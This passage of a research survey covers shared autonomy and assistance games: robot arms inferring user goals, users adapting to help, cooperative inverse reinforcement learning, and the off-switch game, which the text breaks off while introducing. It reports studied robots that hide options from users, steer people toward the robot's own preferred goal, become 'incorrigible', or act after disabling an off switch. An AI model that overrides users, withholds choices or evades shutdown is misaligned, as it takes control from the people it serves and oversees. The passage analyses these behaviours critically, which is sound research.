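The method resembles Gopinath and colleagues' informative moves, since both change the person's situation so that an ordinary choice reveals what they want. But Gopinath's robot actually moves, whereas this assistant shows the person a false choice. The incentive disappears if the person can state the preference without giving anything up, or if they respond optimally, for example by using the choice between two ordinary machines as a code for the preference. Few people would use such a code without agreeing on it first.

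The assistant has another reason to withhold information when users make mistakes. In one example, a noisily rational user chooses between two options for a computer command, picking each with probability proportional to exp(value). The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better option, and a full manual also gives its value. A user who reads the summary compares 0 with an average of 4, chooses correctly 98% of the time, and gains 3.93 on average. A user who reads the manual almost always chooses correctly when the better option is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, so the average gain is 3.86.

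The summary is therefore slightly better, although the manual contains everything in the summary and more. The classic theorem does not apply, because it assumes that the decision-maker uses information without error. The summary's advantage is less than 2% and depends on the assumption that people become careless when little is at stake.

Emmons and colleagues simulated a larger version of the problem, in which a human chose among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers. The human saw one of the numbers for every product, and the assistant saw the other for some of them. The assistant could hide any product from the human. When it had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average result. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding. When the simulated human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products,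 leaving the human no choice. With a more competent human, hiding that many made no use of what the human knew. An assistant that underestimates its user's competence would therefore take away choices the user could have made well.

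## Users who adapt to the robot, and robots that plan for it

Some participants in the grasping study by Javdani and colleagues learned to let the arm do most of the work and only nudged it toward the right object. When the arm was already moving in a direction that brought it closer to every object, one of them never pushed in that direction. This behavior contradicts the assumption in hidden-goal models that the robot's help does not change how a person steers.

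A robot that ignores how its user adapts to it can misread the user. Someone may let go of the joystick because the arm is going the right way, but when the arm is far from any object, the robot does not count letting go as evidence that the arm is on course.

### How people adjust to help

Aronson and Short (2024) studied this adjustment directly in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*. In a computer game, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles drifting around a window. The ball was hard to control because it could cross the window in under a second. Each person played for a minute without help, a minute with an equal blend of their command and the software's, and a minute of "guided autonomy". In guided autonomy, the software moved the ball by itself and used the key presses only as evidence about which bubble the person wanted.

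With more help, people popped more bubbles and played differently. With the blend, 11 of the 24 described aiming at clusters of bubbles and 10 described steering in a general direction, leaving the fine aiming to the software. With guided autonomy, 10 described pressing keys at random and 8 described pressing as little as possible. The recorded key presses fitted these accounts, since players changed direction less as help increased.

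The guided autonomy result poses a problem for goal inference. The key presses served only as evidence of the user's goal, and many people stopped choosing them carefully. This did little harm in a game where one bubble was as good as another, but it would do more harm if a robot arm had to fetch a particular cup.

In a second study, Aronson and Short set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited 30 passers-by to lower it onto one of two cups of sweets. The assistance software steered the arm toward three points around the cups, none of them above a cup. With control split equally, participants grasped a cup in 35% of their first 120 trials. The five most successful then tried a harder version, in which the robot moved faster and had 80% of the control. They still succeeded in half their trials.

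A user with a 20% share of control cannot stop the arm by pushing straight against it. Several participants found places where the arm stayed nearly still and started the descent from there. The researchers had not designed these resting points, which arose from how the assistance responded to steering. One participant began by moving the arm around to see how it reacted. A robot that treats every push as a step toward a goal would take those movements as evidence of the participant's goal.

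Participants did slightly better in the later trials of each set, by 0.3 of a cup on average. Many had watched others play before their turn, so the study gives stronger evidence that people can work around bad assistance than it does about how fast they learn. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), a study of a partly autonomous robotic hand, completion times fell by 23.3% over three trials, with most of the improvement by the second.

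In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024), Aronson and Short model the assistance as a dynamical system that the user has to control. The user is therefore also steering the robot's belief. Suppose the odds start even, each push triples them in favor of the object it points toward, and someone pushes toward the cup ten times before deciding on the bottle. The odds are then 59,049 to 1 for the cup, and it takes ten equally clear pushes toward the bottle to bring them back to even.

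A robot could also estimate how far its user takes it into account. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) start with a person who plans as if the robot did not exist, as in the hidden-goal models. They compute the robot's best response to that person, then a more sophisticated person's best response to that robot, and so on. During the task, the robot compares the actual motion with what each kind of person would have produced, giving recent evidence more weight. It then picks the action with the lowest expected loss over all of them. In simulation, this led to lower losses than responding only to the most likely kind. The researchers did not test the method with people, and the robot cannot recognise a user who fits none of the prepared models.

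### Estimating how stubborn the user is

Ascencio Trejo and colleagues' robot adapts to how people steer, but it and the person pursue the same known objective throughout. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) let the person's goal change in response to the robot.

In the paper's example, a table holds two bottles. The user steers toward the left one, but the robot rates the right one higher, perhaps because the left one is too heavy to lift safely. At each step in the model, the user looks at the robot's last move, infers which bottle it is heading for, and switches to that bottle with a probability called their adaptability, which ranges from 0 (never switches) to 1 (always switches). The robot cannot observe the user's adaptability, so it keeps a belief over both that number and the user's current goal.

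Disagreement is what makes adaptability visible. Suppose the robot moves clearly to the right and the person keeps pushing left. Someone with adaptability 0.75 would do that only a quarter of the time, while someone with adaptability 0 would always do it. If the robot starts with five equally likely values, and each push shows plainly which bottle the person wants, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

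| Adaptability | At the start | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The average falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.17. If the person had switched at the first disagreement, it would have risen to 0.75. Real joystick input is noisier, so the robot's estimate moves more slowly.

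The robot also has to make its own goal clear. If it moves straight ahead, it could be heading for either bottle. The person cannot tell which one it is aiming for, so the model halves the chance that they will switch to the right one.

### When the robot insists and when it yields

In this model, the robot makes every motion of the arm itself and uses the joystick input only as information. Nikolaidis and colleagues set the reward at 11 for the right bottle and 10 for the left. A robot that maximised only this reward would always go right and ignore the person, so they added a penalty of 0.32 for each step in which the robot appears to be pursuing a different goal from the person's.

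The right bottle is worth 1 more in reward, and each step of open disagreement loses 0.32, so the gain outweighs three steps of disagreement (0.96) but not four (1.28). If the robot knew the person's adaptability, it could expect the disagreement to last 1/adaptability steps. At an adaptability of 0.75, that is 1.3 steps, which lose 0.43, so insisting is worthwhile. At 0.25 it is four steps, and the robot does better to yield. The break-even adaptability is 0.32. This calculation leaves out the model's discount on later rewards. It also leaves out the option, available in the full plan, of insisting for a step or two to see how the person reacts.

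Unfortunately, the same arithmetic also makes the robot keep going once it is within three steps of the right bottle, even if the person will never agree, because the penalty totals at most 0.96. In the researchers' simulations, some stubborn users began by moving forward, and by the time the robot had recognised them as stubborn, it was already close to its own goal and continued to it. The robot's deference depends entirely on the penalty its designers chose. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, it could insist for nine steps and still gain more than it lost.

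The model also takes a lot of computation to solve. The bottle task needed only 520 states because the arm moved between a few dozen fixed positions. Javdani and colleagues consider the approach more general than their own but intractable for continuous motion.

### Two bottles and 51 people

Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 51 people to clear two bottles off a table with a joystick-controlled arm. Each participant said which bottle they wanted first, and the experimenters then made the other one the robot's preferred goal. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots:

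- The fixed robot always went to its own preferred bottle.
- The one-way robot inferred the person's goal and helped with it.
- The mutual-adaptation robot used the full model.

Of the 16 people with the mutual-adaptation robot, 12 went along with its choice at least once and 9 did so in the last trial. Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot. With the one-way robot, 15 of 17 people took their own bottle every time. The researchers scored performance by the reward of the bottle reached. The fixed robot did best, followed by the mutual-adaptation robot and then the one-way robot, and both differences were significant.

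People trusted the mutual-adaptation robot more than the fixed one (p = 0.010), giving it an average rating of 3.94 out of 5. The one-way robot got the highest trust ratings, but its lead over the mutual-adaptation robot was not significant. Those two groups had only 16 and 17 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. The comparison with the fixed robot is weakened by a difference in instructions. The experimenters told the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they did not warn the fixed robot's group, whose inputs it never followed.

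*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar results from experiments in which people and robots carried objects together or moved around each other. Team performance was better, and trust was comparable.

### Whether steering the user is still assistance

The argument for steering users is that they sometimes choose badly for reasons a robot can detect. Nikolaidis and colleagues mention users who pick an unstable grasp or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. Somebody who wants a clear table probably doesn't care much about starting with the left bottle. If that bottle is likely to slip, a robot that steers them to the other one is helping them clear the table.

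The model does not check this. The value of each bottle comes from the robot's reward function, and the person's preference appears only as a penalty for disagreeing with them. A robot with a wrong estimate of the bottle's weight would steer people in the same way. The model also cannot distinguish someone who has decided the robot's choice is better from someone who has given up, because both stop pushing left.

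The experiment does not settle the matter either. The "better" bottle was better only because the experimenters had labelled it that way in the software, and participants gained nothing by switching to it. They probably cared little which bottle they chose, which would have made their choice easy to give up. The result shows that a robot arm can change what people do, but not whether the change leaves them better off. The performance score could not be used to tell, since every switch to the robot's bottle counted as an improvement.

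*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as changing how a person acts in a way that increases the robot's own expected reward. The definition does not require the person to benefit. In the paper's first experiments, a simulated autonomous car earned its reward by slowing human drivers down. The 45 online participants and 10 people at a steering wheel gave way to it at first, but over 36 encounters they learned to ignore or avoid it.

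Those drivers had good reason to resist, so the result may not carry over to a helpful arm. But Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that adaptability stays fixed during a task, and they observed only three trials per person. Someone who uses the arm every day might learn that it yields after two refusals, and hold out. To address this, Sagheb and colleagues model how the person will change over repeated encounters, and in two further user studies this made the robot's influence last longer. Such a method makes it more important to give the robot the right reward, because users can no longer count on outgrowing a bad influence.

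*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) accepts influence that furthers the user's own goals if it is open and an informed user can refuse it. The mutual-adaptation robot lets most people refuse, but they can't make an informed choice because it pulls to the right without giving a reason. If the robot knows that the left bottle is too heavy, it could say so and let the person choose. That would be better help than dragging the arm away, at least when there is time to read a message.

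### Showing users the robot's belief

Most displays in shared autonomy are simpler and show the goal the robot has inferred. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020), people were more willing to hand over control when augmented reality showed them the robot's intended goal and path.

A display also changes what people's inputs mean. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues found that people gave less input when they could see the robot's belief. Users could let go once the robot had the right goal, and they had a reason to keep pushing if it did not. The team therefore changed the robot's model of the user so that it penalises effort more when the display already favours the person's goal. Suppose the display gives the fork a probability of 0.8 and the spoon 0.2, and the user makes a push of size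 1 that brings the arm equally close to both. Under the old model, these probabilities stay the same. Under the new one, a person who wanted the fork would have had little reason to push, so the fork's probability drops to about 0.69. When the user lets go, the robot gradually takes more control.

Twelve people tried this version in three kitchen tasks. They used less input than they did with the old algorithm and the same display, and they rated the robot as better at predicting their goals. Part of the reduction in input may come from the way the robot takes over when the user lets go, which the study did not test separately.

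In a broader comparison reported in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, twenty-five people used a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. They tried direct control, assistance without feedback, and the same assistance with four kinds of feedback. The simple visual display drew a box around the object the robot inferred was the target, and the detailed one showed a box and confidence score for every candidate. The simple spoken version named each new guess, and the detailed one read out the confidence scores. The table gives the share of participants who preferred each version.

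| Version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance, no feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Simple spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Detailed spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Simple visual | 24% | 48% |
| Detailed visual | 52% | 16% |

Only three people in each task preferred a version without feedback. All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time in which the robot's guess about the goal was right and reduced how often that guess changed. The inference software was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from people steering differently once they knew what the robot had inferred.

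Showing the whole belief did not improve accuracy further. People liked the confidence scores when there were few objects on the table, but in the cluttered task one participant "did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Trust rose significantly only with the simple visual display in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

### Users who change their minds

*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* conveyed the robot's intention through the arm's motion instead of a screen. While the robot was unsure of the goal, the arm moved less freely when pushed away from the robot's best guess than when pushed toward it. Once the robot's confidence passed a threshold, it pulled the arm toward the inferred goal.

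Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, grasped stationery from a desk in three scenarios. In one they kept the same goal, in another they switched once, and in the third they wavered, for example from A to B and back to A. A sound told them when to switch. The researchers measured disagreement by the angle between the person's command and the robot's, on a scale from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions.

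Users finished the tasks faster with ordinary shared autonomy than with unassisted control, but the assistance did not noticeably reduce disagreement. When users wavered, disagreement was higher with ordinary assistance than with none. The guidance field shortened the tasks further and reduced disagreement, most clearly in the two scenarios where goals changed.

The robot may have caused some of that agreement. A screen leaves the person to decide how to respond, whereas an arm that resists some directions and pulls in others also pushes the person toward its guess. If the guess is right, the push helps efficiently. If the person has just changed their mind, lower disagreement could mean that they understood the robot sooner and corrected it, or that they found it easier to go along. In this study, the sound had already determined which item participants had to end up with, so they could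 not go along with a wrong guess.

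## Assistance as a game between human and robot

People who get used to a robot arm start to choose their inputs for the effect on its software. A hidden-goal MDP cannot represent this because it treats the person's policy as fixed. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made the person a second player, who shares the robot's reward and can act to inform the robot. Researchers now usually call this model an assistance game.

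The original name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. It usually assumes that the person is an expert who does the task efficiently and ignores anyone watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is a poor way to teach. For example, someone who wants a robot to make the coffee should show it where the spare coffee is, but a person efficiently making one cup wouldn't do that.

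### The human as a player

An assistance game has these components:

- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- S and T are the states and the transition probabilities, as in the hidden-goal MDP, except that T now depends on both players' actions at once.
- Θ is the set of reward parameters. Each θ in it describes one thing the human might want, and only the human sees the true θ.
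- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward, which both players receive.
- P₀ is the probability distribution of the starting state and θ, which both players know.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ. At each step, both players see the state and choose their actions, then receive the same reward and see what the other did.

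Fern and colleagues' list of components included π, the person's policy, but this list does not. The human's policy is now part of the solution, which is the pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the most reward on average. Because the players share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though the designer has not added a reward for teaching or learning.

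Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal MDP as the special case of their model in which θ is a goal state, except that the hidden-goal MDP treats the person as part of the environment. *AssistanceZero* (2025) counts both models as assistance games.

### One planner for two players

Problems in which two cooperating players have different information are usually much harder than POMDPs. Each player has to account for everything the other may have seen, so the hidden state includes both players' histories, which grow at every step. General methods for such problems take doubly exponential time.

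In an assistance game, the human has only one private fact, θ, and learns it at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, a table with one action for each possible θ. The human takes the action listed for the true θ. The coordinator sees that action and updates its belief about θ.

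The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). There are |S| × |Θ| hidden states, which is 3,000 for an arm with 1,000 positions and three candidate objects. By the theorem, for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy with the same reward, so the coordinator's best policy gives the best pair.

In any POMDP, the past affects the best plan only through the belief it has produced. Some optimal pair of policies therefore uses only the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it retains everything the players need from the past. If the robot assigns probability 0.75 to the cup being the person's goal, it does not have to remember whether the person made one push toward the cup, or two toward it and one equally clear push away.

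The human's policy in the pair also depends on the robot's belief, so the human has to know or estimate that belief. This is another reason to show users what the robot has inferred.

With four joystick directions and ten objects, the human has 4¹⁰ possible decision rules. If the robot has five possible motions, the coordinator must still choose among more than five million combinations at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces this number while keeping the solution optimal. A plan for the robot specifies how it will respond to anything the human does, so for each θ the planner can work out which human action is best against that plan and ignore every other decision rule. That leaves only the five robot motions to choose from.

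In a cooking game with two ingredients, the standard method took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and ran out of memory with four. The new method took 0.3 seconds with six recipes. It also works for a noisily rational human, whereas the original reduction assumes a perfectly rational one. Some games are still hard, since solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete in general, and games with too many goals to list need other methods.

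### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game to show that working efficiently can be the wrong way to teach a robot. A human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the human knows θ, and the robot starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

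The robot gets no more evidence before it acts, so it does best to act as if θ equaled the average value under its belief. It makes 50 of each if that average is between 4/9 and 5/9, and 90 of one kind otherwise.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to work this way concludes only that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

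| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 on their own two items, the human gains 4.1 on the robot's.

The human should signal by making one of each when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas a human working alone would make one of each only at exactly 0.5. Making one of each leads to a total worth 51 whatever θ is. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), which equals 51 at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. Making two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ, which equals 51 at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554.

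The robot has no reason to change its responses once the human follows this rule. One of each now means that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but its average is still 0.5. Two staples mean that θ is below 41/92, so 90 staples are still the best response. Each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

The average benefit is small here, because signalling changes the outcome for only about 11% of preferences. Over all preferences, it adds 0.27 to an average total of 69. The benefit was much larger in a simulated navigation task, where a simulated human demonstrated a route through a grid and the robot then had to earn as much reward as it could on its own. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while a demonstrator who was teaching also visited the other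 good areas. Teaching cut the robot's average loss, relative to a robot that knew the reward, from 11.3 to 0.2 when three features determined the reward and from 16.1 to 4.3 when ten did. It helped even though the robot assumed in every run that the demonstrator was efficient.

### A literal robot and a person who acts alone

The robot in these examples is a literal robot, meaning it interprets human actions as if the person were working alone. The usual robot in shared autonomy, such as the arm built by Javdani and colleagues, is also literal. In game terms, its designers fix the human's policy as that of a noisy expert working alone and look for the robot's best response.

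Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the person's best response to such a robot is sometimes to stop behaving like that expert. The earlier example with two objects ahead of the gripper shows how this could happen with a joystick. A 10-centimetre push straight toward the left object shortens the distance to it by only 1.5 centimetres more than the distance to the right one. A push of the same length directly to the left brings the gripper only 1.2 centimetres closer to the left object but takes it 3.5 centimetres further from the right one, a difference of 4.7. Javdani and colleagues' robot bases its inference on this difference while the objects are far away. If the push straight toward the left object doubles the odds that the person wants it, the sideways push multiplies those odds by more than eight.

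When a robot arm hedges between possible goals, it moves forward by itself, and the person only has to indicate which side they want. Steering sideways toward an object that is mostly ahead then makes sense, although nobody would do it working alone. One participant in Javdani and colleagues' grasping study may have found this.

### People who teach and robots that expect it

A pragmatic robot assumes that people choose their actions partly to inform it. This makes the problem circular, because the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on why the person chose that action. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) used a model of teaching from cognitive science to look for a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, a pair of policies in which the person's actions and the robot's interpretations are consistent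 with each other.

Let b be the robot's belief, and let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the total reward the team can expect if the human takes action a_H, the robot takes a_R and the human wants θ. The human is noisily rational:

p(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a higher β means a more reliable human. The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule, using these probabilities:

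b′(θ) ∝ p(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) b(θ)

This looks like the update for a literal robot, but Q now depends on everything the robot will do later with its new belief b′. An action that informs the robot has a higher Q, so the human is more likely to choose it, and the robot takes this into account when it updates its belief. Q, the human's choices and the belief update all depend on each other, so the planner has to solve for all three together, working backward from the last step of the task.

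In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot helping in the kitchen believes the person wants salad. Only the salad contains spinach, and in the second turn the person does nothing. A literal robot continues to believe the person wants salad. A pragmatic robot infers that a person who wanted salad would have added spinach by now, so it makes soup. In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, the person adds tomatoes to signal soup and does nothing to signal a sandwich. Waiting has no fixed meaning, so the robot interprets it by considering what else the person could have done.

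Fisac and colleagues simulated a kitchen with four recipes. The table shows how often the team made the right one.

| Human's reliability | Literal robot, human acts alone | Pragmatic robot, human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never makes a mistake | 71% | 100% |

Both the human and the robot change between the two columns, so the comparison does not show which change matters. Malik and colleagues varied them separately in a game with four recipes. When the simulated human taught without making mistakes, the pragmatic robots always succeeded, as did a literal robot that assumed the human made no mistakes. When the teacher sometimes made mistakes, that literal robot succeeded 97% of the time, about as often as the pragmatic ones. A second literal robot, which expected mistakes, succeeded only 75% of the time with either teacher.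 When the human acted alone without mistakes, all the robots succeeded between 67% and 74% of the time. Most of the gain in this game therefore came from the human's teaching.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with each of two virtual robots. The human and robot had two turns to make a recipe together. The researchers told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that did not. With two, three or four possible recipes, the robots did about equally well. With five, the pragmatic robot (the "student") did significantly better, and 10 of the 12 participants preferred it overall. The labels may have influenced that preference, and each person tried each number of recipes only once per robot.

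Many participants reported behaving the same way with both robots. One was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible." This suggests that some people teach without much regard to whether the robot expects it. However, most of these participants had a technical background, and the task was very short.

### Agreeing on what an action means

A game can have several equilibria. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button to make a robot fetch a red or a blue object. Most people would press red for red, but pressing blue for red works equally well if the robot interprets it that way. If the person follows one convention and the robot assumes the other, the robot fetches the wrong object every time.

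The coordinator in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assigning both policies in advance, but a real person has not agreed on a code with the robot before using the joystick. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that pulls slot-machine levers for a person who is still learning which one pays best. If the person's choices serve purely as a code, the team can learn as fast as theoretically possible, but it can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes them differently.

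Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the obvious code, such as red for red. When no code is obvious, the players may have to learn one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed a pair of learning algorithms for this, one for each player. The human's algorithm rarely changes its policy, and the assistant's adapts quickly after each change. Over many rounds, their average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. The guarantee holds only if the human follows the algorithm, and real users may change their habits more often than it allows.

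### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

In the recipe games, a literal robot did well when the human taught. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) describes a game in which the human cannot teach a literal robot.

A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes. The person places the first block and the robot puts the second on top of it, as both shapes require. The person then places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The wide shape needs both of these blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

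Let b be the robot's belief that the person wants the wide shape, and suppose the person places the third block at the side. Someone working alone would always do this for the wide shape. For the tall shape, they could place either block first, so they would do it half the time. Bayes' rule gives a literal robot the new belief

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.25, the new belief is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts the last block on top, completing it. If the person instead places the third block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and adds the last block at the side. So a person who wants the wide shape gets the tall one wherever they place the third block.

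Lazarski and Fisac call 2b/(1 + b) an inference ceiling. Assuming that the person is more reliable does not raise it, because a block at the side is a perfectly good move for both shapes. The ceiling is below 1/2 whenever b is below 1/3, so a literal robot that starts with b below 1/3 always builds the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible, meaning the user cannot correct it. A separate game models the related problem of whether a robot will let a person switch it off.

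With more goals, there is the same kind of limit on how confident the robot can become from one action. A literal robot that assumes an error-free person rules out every goal for which the observed action is not among the best. For each remaining goal, it divides its prior belief by the number of best actions for that goal, then rescales the results to add up to one. If more than one goal remains, the robot cannot become certain of any of them from that action.

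### How a pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling

Lazarski and Fisac's pragmatic robot first imagines a person who works alone and a literal robot that learns from that person but sometimes chooses the worse response. It then imagines a teacher who chooses actions by predicting how the literal robot will respond. Finally, it interprets the real person's action as if this teacher had chosen it.

Suppose b is 0.25 and the imagined literal robot has a reliability of 1, on the same scale as β for people. The table shows the average reward the teacher would expect from each move.

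| Teacher wants | Third block at the side | Third block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

For the tall shape, both moves are correct, but they affect the imagined robot differently. A block on top makes it certain of the tall shape, so it rarely goes wrong. A block at the side leaves its belief split 0.4 to 0.6, and it often puts the last block in the wrong place. A teacher who wants the tall shape therefore places a block on top, and only one who wants the wide shape places a block at the side. If the pragmatic robot assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake, seeing a block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape from 0.25 to 1. It then places the last block at the side and completes the wide shape.

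How well this works depends on how much noise the robot assumes. With a teacher of reliability 5, the belief rises to 0.86, still enough for the robot to build the wide shape. But if the imagined literal robot has a reliability of 10 instead of 1, it almost always completes the tall shape after either move. A teacher who wants the tall shape then gains only 0.04 by choosing the clearer move, down from 0.56. The pragmatic robot's belief rises only to 0.29, so the robot builds the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac show that, for b below 1/3, the teacher's reliability has to grow exponentially with the imagined robot's reliability for the signal to stay clear. A designer can choose a suitable noise level for the robot's calculation, but a real user also has to see the block on top as the clearer move.

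The researchers proved that this short chain of reasoning is enough for what they call action-separable games. Such a game meets two conditions:

- Each goal has its own best teaching actions, which are not the best for any other goal.
- Teaching costs nothing, so after any of these actions, the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

When both conditions hold and the person and robot are perfectly rational, the person's first action reveals the goal, and the team earns as much reward as one in which both know the goal from the start. No pair of policies could earn more, so the solution is optimal for a task of any length. An algorithm can check the conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

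The block game meets both conditions, but the paperclip game does not, because the human gives up a little reward to signal and three actions cannot identify infinitely many values of θ. A modal joystick can also fail them, because the current mode may have no push that distinguishes the goals, and switching modes takes time. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) had noted that pragmatic-pedagogic methods are not guaranteed to give every hypothesis its own signal. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work games in which one action is best for several goals. They tested their method only by calculation in the block game, with two shapes and a simulated user.

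### When people do not teach

The main objection to pragmatic robots comes from Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, who asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. They proved that the possible pairs always rank in this order, from best to worst, although neighbouring pairs can tie:

1. a pragmatic robot with a person who teaches
2. a literal robot with a person who teaches
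3. a literal robot with a person who acts alone
4. a pragmatic robot with a person who acts alone

The proof compares neighbouring pairs. A teacher does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher. With a literal robot, a teacher by definition does at least as well as someone who acts alone. Someone who acts alone does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best response to that person. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who acts alone, so if the robot has to be wrong about the person, it is safer for it to be literal.

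The block game shows how large the risk is. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape and the robot knows this. The table gives the share of people who get the shape they want if nobody makes mistakes.

| Robot | Everyone teaches | Everyone acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic | 100% | 62.5% |

The pragmatic robot fails people who want the tall shape and happen to start with the block at the side. It does better than the literal robot on average if more than a third of people teach. If only 1% of people want the wide shape, about 98% have to teach for the pragmatic robot to do better.

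Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of robot on existing data from 60 online participants. Each participant moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where each of the three colours was either safe or lost them points. In half the experiment, the instructions mentioned only the participant's own score. In the other half, they also offered a bonus based on how well another person did after watching. The robots had to work out from the recorded moves which colours were safe. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who were not teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly.

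The researchers suspected that some of the people who were meant to teach had not really taught. The model of a teacher fitted only 70% of them better than the model of someone acting alone did. When the researchers simulated this mix of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves better did not help, and Milli and Dragan proved that a better predictor of behaviour can be worse at inferring what people want.

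Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives them more control over the outcome. This is true in the block game, where a person can get either shape from a pragmatic robot by placing the third block in the right spot, but only the tall one from a literal robot with b below 1/3. The reply is compatible with Milli and Dragan's theorem, because the theorem is about how well the team does with the person's actual behaviour, while the reply is about what the person could achieve after learning how the robot responds. Someone who uses a robot arm every day may well learn this, but a first-time user may not.

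Milli and Dragan propose keeping robots simple and making them easier for people to teach. Malik and colleagues' simulations fit that advice, since a literal robot with a good teacher did as well as a pragmatic one. The block game is an exception, because no move by the person can teach the literal robot that they want the wide shape.

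## The off-switch game and the limits of obedience

The robot in the block game misread its user's correction. A robot can also prevent correction by acting before the person can object. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice with a very small assistance game.

### Acting, shutting down or asking

A robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

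- It can act at once, for example after disabling its off switch. Both players receive U.
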